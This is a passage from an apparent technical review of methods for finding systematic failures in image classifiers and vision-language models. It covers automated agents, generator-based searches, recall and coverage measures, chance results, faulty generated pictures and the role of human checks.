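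However, this score may exaggerate the benefit, because SAIA uses almost the same measure to decide when to stop. A separate comparison showed a smaller advantage. For models with strong dependencies, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the planted one about 60% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

Revision made the clearest difference in ten further models, each with two planted attributes. Five responded strongly only when both attributes were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach, while the other five responded strongly when either was present.

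| Models (five of each kind) | Agent | Neither found | One found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | MAIA version | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both attributes needed | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA version | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When the model needs both attributes, a guess that names only one is easy to refute. If SAIA concludes that the model favours wooden benches, many of the ten wooden benches will be away from the beach and score badly, so SAIA will have to look further. Advocates of an agent promise this ability, and the version without revision never managed it, but five models are a very small sample.

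### Stopping early and favouring the familiar

When either attribute is enough, an answer that names only one of them can pass the same test. Ten wooden benches will all score well, and metal benches will score badly unless they are on a beach. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does poorly on these models because it stops once it has found one attribute. Their results only partly support this, because SAIA found just one attribute in one case and neither in three.

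An appendix gives a better explanation for at least one of those cases. For the bench detector, SAIA concluded that the model favours traditional park benches in natural settings, presumably because such benches are often wooden. Even a correct guess about beaches could have failed the test, since many benches in the other set would be wooden and also score well. The problem may be that the agent looks for one description to cover every high score, more than that it stops early. It would have the same difficulty with a classifier that has several unrelated weaknesses.

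To test whether the agent is biased towards familiar ideas, Li and colleagues planted some dependencies that run against stereotype, such as a detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. SAIA described these models less accurately than models that fit the stereotype, although its descriptions still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to bias in the language model, but the image generator could also be responsible. When they prompted it for a person wearing a tie, it almost always produced a man, so the agent would rarely see the images of women in ties that it needed to find the dependency.

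They tested the effect of such a bias using a detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by men. By changing the agent's prompts, they controlled how often the generator drew a man. SAIA reached the right answer at every setting, but needed more rounds when nearly all the pictures showed men. In another test, they replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, and SAIA detected the problem 80% of the time. SAIA can therefore recover from some of its tools' mistakes, though this takes extra work.

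Li and colleagues also report that SAIA considers a wide range of hypotheses. The average CLIP similarity between its hypotheses about one model was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the true descriptions of all 130 models. These figures are hard to believe, because guesses about a single tie detector should resemble each other more than descriptions of detectors for ties, buses and birds do. CLIP also tends to give related sentences much higher similarities than these, and even the least similar set of pairs that Tong and colleagues tabulate averaged 0.69. The figures would make more sense as distances, but then SAIA's hypotheses would be less varied than the true descriptions.

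The instructions also narrow the search by telling SAIA to consider settings, demographic groups, lighting and camera angle, and by giving white dogs and surfboards on beaches as examples. The benchmark contains many planted dependencies of these kinds, including white objects and beach scenes. It doesn't test whether the agent would think of a cause that the instructions don't hint at, such as the red dot that made a model mistake an envelope for a ping-pong ball.

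Small samples remain a problem too. If half of all pictures get high scores whatever they show, a useless description has about a 6% chance of correctly predicting at least 14 of 20 scores. Over ten such attempts, the chance that at least one does this well is about 45%. SAIA's rule compares average scores instead, but its final description still needs a test on new pictures, as HiBug2's small groups do, and on many more than 20.

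Finding a dependency also doesn't establish a systematic failure. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, a detector used in driving research, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. For teachers, it was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without. The pedestrian result would be alarming if the photographs were otherwise alike, but Li and colleagues don't report matching them for the size or distance of the people. The teacher result may not be a fault, because without a classroom there is often nothing to show that an adult is a teacher. In both cases, someone still has to measure how often the model is wrong.

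### Searches on current vision-language models

Search programs that target vision-language models often learn through training instead of writing out hypotheses. *FuzzingRL*, for example, covers 24 abilities that these models should have, such as judging depth. Its question generator has eight roles. In one, it rewrites a question without changing the meaning, so contradictory answers reveal an error even if nobody knows the correct answer. In another, it adds a plausible detail that the picture doesn't support. *FuzzingRL* reports that these roles made the questions harder for the tested model even before any training.

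*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* offers some evidence that a search will miss failures if it stops at the first one it confirms. Its questioner began with simple questions that exploited the tested model's basic weaknesses, and found some of the other failures only later in training. The trained questioners exposed failures in 11 skills that none of the other methods had reached. However, the questioner only produces questions, so it doesn't explain what the failures have in common.

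Researchers still use agents like MAIA, though not always to look for failures. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses one to name the visual concepts inside a network. It runs on models small enough for a researcher's own computer, whereas Rott Shaham and colleagues had found in 2024 that freely available models lagged far behind GPT-4V. The agent's instructions recommend testing one to three prompts or edits at a time, and after 25 rounds it receives an instruction to conclude.

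Newer language models may be better experimenters than GPT-4V or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will check their conclusions against the pictures. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tested this by swapping the picture for a similar one and checking whether models that claimed to look again noticed the change. Versions of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL mostly missed it, and those trained to reason at length were nearly three times as vulnerable as the ordinary versions. The models attended to the picture again when the user gave a new instruction, but not when they only said they were re-examining it. SAIA's design fits this finding because the request to revise comes from outside the agent's reasoning, along with new pictures and measured scores.

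## How much of the failure space a search reaches

An agent that checks each conclusion against new pictures can still report one failure and miss ten others. How much it misses depends on its coverage, a word researchers use for different things. PromptAttack covers a list, so a tester can say exactly which colours, backgrounds and kinds of weather it has tried. An open search covers whatever the generator draws from a plain prompt, which may include things nobody would list. Both can miss things the classifier will encounter in use. A list of minivan colours leaves out roof boxes, and a generator can leave out rare scenes. Wiles and colleagues give the example of a lawnmower falling from the sky. ImageNet's training set contains such a photograph, but a generator might almost never draw one from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a lawnmower".

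### A hundred kinds of car

Metzen and colleagues measured how much of their small domain of 100 kinds of car a plain prompt misses compared with a list of explicit prompts. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 images from the prompt "An image of a car." They generated another 40,000 from prompts that named a colour, a type and a background, requesting each of the 100 kinds equally often. They then used CLIP to estimate which kind of car each image showed.

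If the generator had followed the explicit prompts perfectly, each kind would have made up 1% of the images. The measured shares were reasonably close, with the 95% confidence interval for every kind above 0.5%. With the bare prompt, the interval for at least one kind was entirely below 0.01%, about what it would be if none of the 40,000 images showed that kind. A search that started from the bare prompt would almost certainly miss a classifier failure that occurred only on cars of that kind.

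The good result for explicit prompts is partly due to the design of the experiment, because the researchers requested every kind 400 times. The experiment therefore tests whether Stable Diffusion generates the kind requested, which it mostly did. CLIP's top-ranked kind matched the prompt for about 89% of the images overall and for at least 85% within every kind. The comparison is also slightly unfair to open search, which uses the bare prompt only to collect its first errors and then generates more images from captions.

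Using CLIP as the judge could have biased these figures. CLIP had no "none of these" option, so a silver car in a car park had to count as one of the 100 kinds. It also scored colour, background and type separately, and might have counted a white car in front of a green forest as a green car. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a CLIP-type text encoder, so the generator and the judge may share some mistakes. These problems could make the 89% too high. They are much less likely to explain the more than fiftyfold difference between the two prompts, because CLIP recognised all 100 kinds when the prompts named them. Having people check a few hundred images would show how far to trust the 89%.

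### Snow and blue crayfish

A search that starts from a bare prompt can miss conditions that cause far more errors than the ones it finds, as Wiles and colleagues' study of Persian cats shows. Their search found that a green background raised the rate of serious errors from 0.11% to 0.64%. But when the prompt added "it is walking in the snow", the rate was 8.15%, nearly 13 times the rate with a green background. Snow also better explained the error they were looking for, the label "snow leopard". The ResNet-50 gave that label to 0.016% of the snowy cats, five times the rate for cats on a green background.

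The search probably missed snow because the generator seldom draws it unless the prompt mentions it. Errors of every kind affected only 0.11% of the plain cat pictures. If the failure rate for cats in snow is always about 8%, they can make up at most about 1.3% of those pictures, and the true share must be well below that because other cats fail too. The search had only 20 "snow leopard" errors to caption, and perhaps no more than two of them showed snow.

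Generators can also draw rare things far too often. By one estimate, about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. Wiles and colleagues found a blue one in 9 of 100 images generated from the plain crayfish prompt. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% interval, about 4%, is 400 times the natural rate. The researchers point out that generators mirror the pictures and captions on the web, where people presumably post blue crayfish because they are unusual.

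This distorts the error rates as well as the search. Suppose a classifier failed on every blue crayfish and on no others. Testing it on images generated from the plain prompt would give an error rate of about 9%, while testing it on a random sample of wild crayfish would give 0.01%. Which figure is more useful depends on where the classifier will be used. If people will use it to sort photographs from the web, 9% may be closer to the error rate they would see.

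### What a short caption leaves out

Some failures occur in the generated images but are lost when a model captions them. In one case, the classifier had labelled a crayfish "chainlink fence". The caption described the crayfish as very detailed, orange and facing the camera, with two antennae. Wiles and colleagues say the reason for the error was obvious to them from the image but hard to put into a few words. The caption doesn't contain enough detail to recreate the image, so the classifier may label new images made from it correctly. The search would then drop the caption without reporting the failure.

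A list of attributes has the same limit, because someone has to write each entry as a phrase. For layouts that are hard to describe, Metzen and colleagues suggest giving the generator a sketch of the scene. They also mention Textual Inversion for visual concepts that ordinary words don't convey. Poses and textures are also hard to specify in words. "Rear view" covers a wide range of angles, yet Boreiko and colleagues found a detector whose errors vanished when the car was rotated by ten degrees.

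Searches that don't rely on words still miss some failures. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested four programs that group photographs by their image vectors, without captions. All four were less likely to find a failure if its definition included an object's position in the picture. The type of feature in the definition made less difference to the results of the two programs that used the classifier's own vectors than to those of the two that used another model's. Vectors from a general-purpose model may not record the feature that defines a failure.

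### What a clean result shows

Suppose a tester generates n images from one prompt and the classifier labels them all correctly. If its true failure rate on such images is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, and the approximation is good unless n is very small.

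| Images, all labelled correctly | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 20,000 | 0.015% |

PromptAttack generates 16 images per subgroup, so even if a model classifies all of them correctly, its true failure rate on that subgroup could be as high as 17%. That is acceptable for ranking subgroups but not for declaring one safe. Even 20,000 images can be too few to reveal a real error. In one experiment, Wiles and colleagues generated up to 20,000 images of plain flies per run, and the share labelled "bee" was 0.00%. Their main experiment, which used 1.4 million images and a slightly different definition of an error, had put the rate at 0.0014%. A run of 20,000 images with no errors can't rule out that rate, because the upper bound it gives is ten times higher.

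The bound also applies only to the prompt and generator that produced the images. If the failure rate is 0.11%, a test on 300 plain images of Persian cats would find no serious error about 72% of the time. The tester could then correctly claim a failure rate below 1% for such images, even though the classifier fails on 8% of images of cats in snow. Wiles and colleagues note that a probabilistic guarantee about the world would require a generator that matches the true distribution of images. A random sample of photographs from where the classifier is used gives such a guarantee, but only for the average failure rate, and the sample may contain no cats in snow.

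To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a subgroup is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean images, or 5.6 million for all 18,720 minivan subgroups. Some of those claims could still be wrong, because the 95% applies to each subgroup separately. For 95% confidence that all of them hold at once, the tester would need nearly 1,300 images per subgroup, or about 24 million in total. Both totals assume that the classifier makes no mistakes on any of the images.

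### How many known failures each search finds

The usual measure of a search's coverage is *recall*, the share of true failures that it finds. Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate recall for an ordinary classifier, because that would require knowing all its failures, and nobody can check every describable group of photographs. Earlier benchmarks compared search results with a few known failures and left the rest unknown.

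SpotCheck uses simple computer-drawn scenes of squares, circles, rectangles and text. A classifier is trained to detect whether a square is present. The researchers plant failures by giving wrong labels to all training images with a chosen combination of features, such as a small blue square next to a striped circle. Because they know every feature in the images, they can verify that the classifier gets about 99% of the other images right and almost none of the planted ones. They made 100 such classifiers, each with one to three planted failures.

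A planted failure counted as found if the groups a program returned contained at least 80% of its images. A group contributed only if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that failure. Plumb and colleagues also planted failures in classifiers trained on COCO photographs for tasks such as detecting whether an animal is present. These failures included "zebras" and "elephants with people". For this second test, they lowered both thresholds to 50% and used the 65 of 90 classifiers that had learned all their intended failures.

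| Program | Found in drawn scenes | Found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own program, reduces the classifier's representation of each image to two numbers before grouping the images. Even PlaneSpot missed more than half of the failures in photographs, despite the looser thresholds. Domino overtook Spotlight on photographs, partly because it uses CLIP, which was trained on pictures more like photographs than drawn shapes.

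Recall fell as the number of failures in a classifier rose, partly because the programs tended to merge several failures into one group. On photographs, all four programs were also worse at finding failures with narrower definitions. Both weaknesses matter to testers because a real classifier is likely to have many failures, some of them narrow. Tuning won't necessarily help, because a single setting may not find every failure. Two settings of one program did almost equally well on average but found failures of different breadth.

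Plumb and colleagues warn that benchmarks with one planted failure per classifier, like the one Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino, can make a program look better than it is. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) still uses that benchmark's 886 public test cases to compare newer programs. It ranks them by measures of precision, such as the share of a group's top ten images that belong to the planted failure, and a program can score well on these measures without finding a second failure.

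More recent work reports much higher recall, but it answers an easier question. Zhang and colleagues at Apple ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 photographs. Three experienced researchers studied the pooled errors and described 21 systematic failures each for detection and segmentation, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these descriptions. On the detection failures, GH-ESD had a recall of 0.90 and HiBug2 had 0.71, which would be 19 and 15 of the 21.

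GH-ESD did this with only 102 descriptions, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of attributes. The recall figures are probably too high for both. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro used a loose standard to decide whether a description was related to a known failure, and it had also helped write GH-ESD's descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every prediction outside the listed failures with the correct answer. This made the test clean, but it removed any failure that the three experts hadn't recognised or couldn't describe, which are the failures a search is most likely to miss.

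GH-ESD draws its hypotheses from a language model's general knowledge and from descriptions of the photographs. Only 14% of the patterns from the two sources overlapped. On the main measure, precision among the top ten matches, general knowledge alone scored 0.62, the photographs alone 0.21, and both together 0.73. In MultiMon, by contrast, GPT-4's unaided guesses about CLIP did badly. The experts who wrote GH-ESD's answer key probably thought of the same familiar difficulties as the language model, such as half-hidden bicycles. Zhang and colleagues say that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

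Searches over a fixed list have good results mainly for failures on that list, such as the errors Metzen and colleagues planted. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* measures recall by comparing its results with those of an "oracle" that has the dataset's own attribute labels. The comparison shows how much a search loses through faulty labelling, but not which failures the list leaves out.

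Li and colleagues' benchmark for agents provides little evidence about recall. Each of its 130 models has one planted dependency, so a good score doesn't show how many failures an agent would miss in a model with several. Li and colleagues also based most of the dependencies on known weaknesses, so the agent's language model may have been trained on text about them.

There is also little evidence about how much of the failure space text-only and open-ended searches reach. Jiang and colleagues showed that sentences work better than Domino, but on a dataset with only a couple of known failures. Wiles and colleagues confirmed dozens of failures but had no list to compare them with. Their approach is the most likely to find a failure like the envelope with a red dot, and its recall is the hardest to estimate.

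Checking failures also reduces coverage, because it uses images that could have gone towards finding new ones. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied searches for patterns in the behaviour of large generative models. They spent half of each search's budget on finding patterns and half on retesting them, then applied a statistical filter to limit the share of false reports. For the same number of queries, this cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. They count true discoveries because statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, has no clear definition when nobody can list the real effects.

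### A test that could settle it

A fair comparison would give all five kinds of search the same classifiers and budget of images and human time. Each classifier would have many planted failures, both severe and mild. Some would be missing from the labelled photographs, some would lie outside any obvious list, and some would depend on a layout or texture that is hard to name. People who had not designed any of the searches would plant the failures and keep them secret until the end. Human judges would then decide which reports matched the planted failures.

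Metzen and colleagues plant failures in a classifier without retraining it. Li and colleagues do the same and can also adjust how strong the failures are. Both methods rely on another model to recognise the planted condition. Metzen and colleagues use CLIP, which could favour any search that also uses CLIP. Plumb and colleagues caution that planted failures may differ from those that arise naturally.

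A tester could estimate the number of natural failures with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search confirms 40 failures and a second, independent search confirms 30, 10 of which were already on the first list. The second search found a quarter of the first one's failures. If it also found a quarter of all failures, about 120 exist, and the two searches together have missed about half of them. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same easy failures, as two searches that share a generator or a language model probably would.

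## Reported failures that are not the model's fault

Any count of confirmed failures, including the animal-counting estimate, is accurate only if the failures are real. A report that a classifier fails on cows "on a beach" can be wrong in four ways. The pictures may contain no cow, or no beach. The classifier may fail on them for a reason that the description leaves out. Or it may have done badly on that batch by chance.

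| Cause | What the pictures show | Effect | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object | Sand and sea, but no cow | The error rate is too high | Looking for the cow |
| No condition | Cows in a meadow | The rate usually moves towards the baseline | Looking for the beach |
| Wrong description | Beach cows that all happen to be lying down | The failure is real but has the wrong name | Varying beach and posture separately |
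| Chance | Ordinary beach cows | The rate is high only in this batch | Fresh pictures |

Generating more pictures from the same prompt removes chance results but repeats the other three mistakes. Tests that use text vectors instead of pictures can also produce false failures. One such test reported a failure on pink triangles, which the classifier recognised almost perfectly.

### Pictures without the object

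Wiles and colleagues prompted their generator for a realistic photograph of a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side. One resulting picture shows a lemon but no saltshaker. A classifier that answers "lemon" is right, but the test counts this answer as an error. Words with two meanings cause similar problems, since a "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect. Software engineers call such tests invalid inputs, and Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied them empirically in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*.

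Wiles and colleagues measured how often the generator draws the wrong thing by generating ten pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes. Of these 2,000 pictures, 3.95% didn't show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from a different WordNet family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. Their search ignores confusions between closely related classes, so the 1.45% is the relevant figure. They conclude that the generator is generally reliable.

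However, 1.45% is higher than the baseline failure rates for Persian cats, flies and crayfish in the main experiment, which were all below 1%. The generator must have drawn these three classes better than average, or the classifier would have made more apparent errors. Even so, a few wrong pictures could account for much of a failure rate this low.

A tester can correct for wrong pictures if she assumes that the classifier never gives them the label in the prompt. If m is the measured error rate and w is the share of pictures without the object, the error rate on the remaining pictures is

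(m − w) / (1 − w).

With w at 1.45%, the rate for flies on flowers falls from 4.11% to 2.7%, still more than five times the baseline. The result for Persian cats is less certain because a green background raised their rate by only about half a percentage point. One extra wrong picture in about 190, such as a cat drawn more like a lynx, could explain that increase.

The right value of w for these prompts is unknown. Wiles and colleagues measured the 1.45% on unambiguous prompts, and they note that prompts describing several objects in complex relationships lead to more mistakes. Ten pictures per class are also too few to find the classes the generator sometimes gets wrong, because if it gets a class wrong 5% of the time, all ten pictures will be correct about 60% of the time. A tester using the formula should measure w on the prompt that produced the failure.

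The image generator systematically drew the wrong animal for only one of the 200 classes, the porcupine. If nearly every picture from a prompt shows the wrong animal, a classifier that labels them all correctly will seem to fail almost always. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable way to recognise such a false discovery without something like a human judge.

### Pictures without the condition

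Metzen and colleagues call a picture out-of-subgroup if it shows the right object without the stated attributes. Such pictures usually make failures harder to detect. If a classifier fails on 5% of ordinary cows and 20% of cows on beaches, but only 60% of the "beach" pictures show a beach, the measured failure rate will be 14% instead of 20%. Out-of-subgroup pictures cause a false discovery only if the generator replaces the condition with something harder. For example, if a prompt for light rain produces thick fog, the tester may report a problem with rain that the classifier doesn't have.

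Current generators still make many such mistakes. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five generators with 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of mistake, and people judged whether the pictures were correct. The table shows the share of correct pictures for some of the types that matter most to testers.

| Type of prompt | Flux | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
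|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of particular objects | 93% | 97% | 40% |
| Mismatched foreground and background | 76% | 69% | 54% |
| Textures of particular objects | 43% | 63% | 23% |
| Scale | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| Perspective | 33% | 23% | 7% |
| Negation | 25% | 46% | 46% |
| Average of all 27 types | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Hayes and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke mistakes, so an ordinary prompt will do better. Each figure is also based on so few pictures that small differences mean little. The differences between types are more useful, because they show that a tester can now trust the better generators with colours, and to some extent with unusual backgrounds, but not with scale or perspective. The least trustworthy parts of the orange minivan's description are therefore "small" and "rear view", and some of its supposed rear views are indeed side views.

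Generators also tend to draw whatever the prompt mentions. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this over-realization and measure it with 698 prompts. In some, the mentioned object is absent ("no horse anywhere in the scene") or hidden from view. In others, it exists only in someone's thoughts or in a comparison, as when a coach is "as fierce as a tiger". The eight generators drew the object in a way the prompt didn't call for in 41% to 73% of their pictures.

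Those rates overstate how often the generators fail in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues kept a handwritten prompt only if Google's Gemini had already failed on it in at least one of three pictures. This may have especially inflated the rate for Nano Banana, a Gemini model that failed on 95% of the prompts about hidden things. The prompts with an absent object came from templates and were not selected this way. On these, the three proprietary generators each failed at most 12% of the time, and the five open ones 34% to 64%. Huang and colleagues also collected 397 prompts by real users, choosing them only by their wording. Across all the generators, the failure rate on these was 60% for absent objects and 80% for hidden ones.

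These mistakes will mostly make a classifier look better than it is. If a tester requests a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van and the generator puts him in plain view, the detector will find him easily. The best remedy is to leave the unwanted word out of the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried two programs that rewrite prompts before the generator receives them. Ideogram's program often removed the object from the prompt, which cut the failure rate for absent objects to 11% or less on every open generator. Qwen's program tended to add an explicit statement that the object was absent, and the failure rate of Qwen's own generator rose from 64% to 81%. MAIA's instructions also avoid negation.

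### Real failures with the wrong description

Researchers can find a real failure but misidentify it, as when Vendrow and colleagues first took a problem with empty plates for a problem with grass. The image generator caused that confusion, but a captioning model can cause the same kind of mistake by mentioning things that aren't in the picture.

*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the details models invent when describing images follow a pattern. This matters because random inventions wouldn't recur across a whole group of errors. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, was 3.1 times as likely to mention a nonexistent handbag when the picture contained a bus. Another model, LLaVA-OneVision, was 4.6 times as likely to misreport text when there was a sign. In ShareGPT4V, a public collection of machine-written captions, captions were 17.2 times as likely to mention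 a nonexistent white tablecloth when there was a table. That last ratio is less surprising than it looks, since a captioning model would be unlikely to invent a tablecloth in a scene without a table.

Suppose a classifier fails on pictures that contain a bus, and their captions often include the word "handbag". A tester who uses Wiles and colleagues' method will generate new pictures with handbags. Few of them will contain a bus, so the error rate won't rise. She will correctly reject handbags as the cause but miss the failure on buses.

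A wrong description can pass the test if it names something that appears alongside the real cause. If a classifier fails on cakes that stand on tables, and the captions mention a white tablecloth, new pictures with tablecloths will also contain tables. The error rate will rise, and the tablecloth will be wrongly blamed. The tester would notice the mistake only if she also tried bare tables.

Symbal, the program that Varma and colleagues built to find such patterns, groups similar statements from the captions and checks which groups fit their pictures worst. It then looks for what those pictures have in common. They tested it on 420 collections of captioned images, each with one planted pattern. At best, the program's top five guesses included both the false detail and the feature associated with it in 63.8% of the collections. The best language model that received a sample of the data directly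 did so in 17.1%. Symbal is a useful check on a captioning model, but it would miss about a third of such patterns. It was also much worse at naming the associated feature in chest X-rays than in ordinary photographs.

### Chance results among 1,230 subgroups

As with HiBug2's small groups, a large search will report systematic failures even if the classifier has none. Metzen and colleagues tested 1,230 minivan subgroups with 16 pictures each. If a classifier had the same 5% error rate on every subgroup, a tester who only counted errors would still see higher rates in some of them by chance.

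| Errors among 16 pictures | Chance in one subgroup | Expected number of subgroups out of 1,230 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more (at least 19%) | 4.3% | 53 |
| 4 or more (at least 25%) | 0.70% | 9 |
| 5 or more (at least 31%) | 0.086% | 1 |
| 8 or more (at least 50%) | 0.000035% | 0.0004 |

About nine subgroups will show an error rate of at least 25%, five times the true rate. Each will have a specific description, such as "front view, large, green, rainy beach", and a person could probably think of a reason why it should be hard.

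The tester could keep the chance of even one false report below 5% by raising the threshold to seven errors out of 16. But she would then miss about 92% of subgroups with a true error rate of 25%.

Testing the suspicious subgroups again on fresh pictures works much better. In a second batch of 16, each of the nine has only a 0.7% chance of showing four or more errors, so about 94% of the time none of them will. Sixteen pictures are still too few to confirm real failures reliably, however, since a subgroup with a true error rate of 25% will show fewer than four errors about 40% of the time. With 200 fresh pictures each, the chance results will average about ten errors and a subgroup with a true error rate of 25% will average about 50, so the two ranges will barely overlap. This requires 1,800 pictures for the nine subgroups, less than a tenth of the nearly 20,000 in the first search.

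The retest should count only the new pictures. The tester chose the subgroup because the model did badly on the first ones, so including them would overstate the error rate. By this standard, the orange minivan failure is not due to chance. A classifier with a 5% error rate would mislabel about 20 of 400 new pictures, but VGG16 labelled about 100 of them "snowplow".

Metzen and colleagues use a median score to guard against pictures without a minivan, and it also makes it very unlikely that a subgroup will appear to fail by chance. If each picture scores 0 for a correct label and 1 for an error, the median of 16 scores stays at zero unless at least eight are errors. At a true error rate of 5%, the chance that any of the 1,230 subgroups has that many errors is about one in 2,300.

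The same threshold misses many real failures. A subgroup with a true error rate of 25% reaches eight errors only 2.7% of the time, and a subgroup with a 40% error rate does so only 28% of the time. Adding images makes this worse, because the median converges to zero for any error rate below 50%.

The method does better than this in practice because it uses the classifier's probabilities rather than its final labels. VGG16's median probability for "snowplow" was 0.32 on pictures of the small orange minivan, although it gave that label to only a quarter of them. The median can therefore reveal a subgroup where the classifier gives a wrong label substantial probability on most pictures, even if it usually assigns another label. But a tester with the resources for the retest should also rank the subgroups by the average, and use the fresh pictures to remove the extra chance results.

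### Whether discovered groups hold up

Searches of real photographs can mislead in another way, because they choose pictures partly by whether the model got them wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a program returns only the other 10%, the classifier will seem to fail on every such picture. The errors are real, but the classifier may be no worse on zebras with people than on other zebras. The program can also describe a failure too narrowly. If the classifier fails on zebras in general, an engineer who is told it fails on "zebras with people" would collect the wrong photographs.

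Plumb and colleagues define the *false discovery rate* as the share of reported groups that don't belong to any true failure. As with recall, they measure it on classifiers with planted failures. They leave out cases where a program found no planted failure, because it is unclear how many of its reports to count. Those may well be the cases with the most false reports, so the measured rate is probably too low.

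In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people can draw correct conclusions from such groups. They trained an object detector on COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its errors. As a control, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen people looked at 20 photographs from each of several groups and described where they thought the detector did badly. Together they saw 40 different groups and wrote 180 descriptions.

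To check each description, the researchers then used CLIP to rank photographs of the same class by similarity to it, and picked by hand up to 40 that matched. They compared the detector's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the class, and called the description correct if the gap exceeded a set threshold.

People were more likely to write a correct description for a group from Domino or PlaneSpot than for random errors, so the programs helped, but some of the descriptions were still wrong. The number of photographs, out of 20, that fitted a description made no significant difference to whether it was correct. This undermines the common practice of judging such programs by checking whether the pictures in a group have something in common. The zebra example shows why that isn't enough. However, the study is small and can't rule out a weak link between correctness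 and the number of photographs that fit.

People also often described the same group differently. Twenty photographs of missed stop signs might all show snow, dusk and a country road, and a viewer can't tell from the group alone which of these matters. Johnson and colleagues had to check against other photographs, and even that check is approximate. For a detector that finds about 70% of the objects, a sample of 40 photographs gives its accuracy only to within about 14 percentage points either way, so some descriptions near the threshold will have been misclassified.

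### Filters, second opinions and human checks

Many testers use CLIP to remove bad pictures automatically. But CLIP may also reject valid pictures that are hard to recognise, which are the ones the test is supposed to find. In an invented example, a generator is asked for 1,000 pictures of cows on a beach. Fifty of the pictures contain no cow, and the classifier fails on 190 of the other 950. The filter removes all 50 bad pictures, but also 40% of the valid pictures the classifier got wrong and 5% of those it got right.

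| Pictures used | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 24.0% |
| Only those with a cow | 950 | 190 | 20.0% |
| Those that pass the filter | 836 | 114 | 13.6% |

The tester overestimates the true rate by 4 points without the filter and underestimates it by more than 6 with it. The bias depends on how similar the filter's weaknesses are to the classifier's, so it should be largest when the classifier is itself built on CLIP. This is a practical risk, since the filter that Vendrow and colleagues used would reject one in five of ImageNet's own photographs.

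CLIP can also give wrong pictures higher scores than correct ones. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures from the same prompt and generator, one of which wrongly showed an object the prompt excluded. CLIP's score and two similar scores were higher for the wrong picture in 64% to 66% of the pairs. A tester who uses these scores to filter pictures of "a flagpole without a flag" may keep the ones with flags. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to judge whether a picture matches a text, did much better on absent objects, averaging 0.85 for correct pictures and 0.32 for wrong ones. But it too scored the wrong pictures higher when the prompt described something hidden.

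Judge models vary in quality. Hayes and colleagues used one model to answer questions about each picture and another to compare the answers with the prompt. On prompts that some generators got right and others got wrong, this method agreed with people 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore. They also found that on some types of prompt, a model did worse when it saw the original prompt, because it was then more likely to confirm that the picture was correct. Asking "What animal is this?" is therefore safer than asking "Is this a cow on a beach?"

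A tester can also have a stronger classifier label the same pictures, as Metzen and colleagues did for the snowplow errors. If it recognises the object, the picture is probably valid. If it fails too, the tester can't tell whether the picture is bad or both classifiers share a weakness. Shared weaknesses are common. In the two large sets of failures from Wiles and colleagues, a classifier trained on much more data also got about half the pictures wrong. Probably few of those pictures are bad, so dropping them all would mostly discard valid ones.

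The second classifier should at least be of a different type. Wiles and colleagues measured how strongly different classifiers' errors correlate, after adjusting for each classifier's accuracy, where 100% is perfect correlation. The figure was 62% for two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, and 23% for ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50. A picture that both a transformer and a ResNet misclassify is therefore more likely to be bad than one that two transformers misclassify, but a person still has to look at it.

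Human checks are the most reliable remedy, and they need not take long if done after the retest. Checking 50 pictures from each of nine subgroups means looking at 450 pictures instead of nearly 20,000. The checkers should see both correctly labelled pictures and errors without knowing which are which, because they may otherwise judge the errors more strictly. They should also record separately whether the object and the condition are present, since a missing object inflates the error rate while a missing condition usually lowers it.

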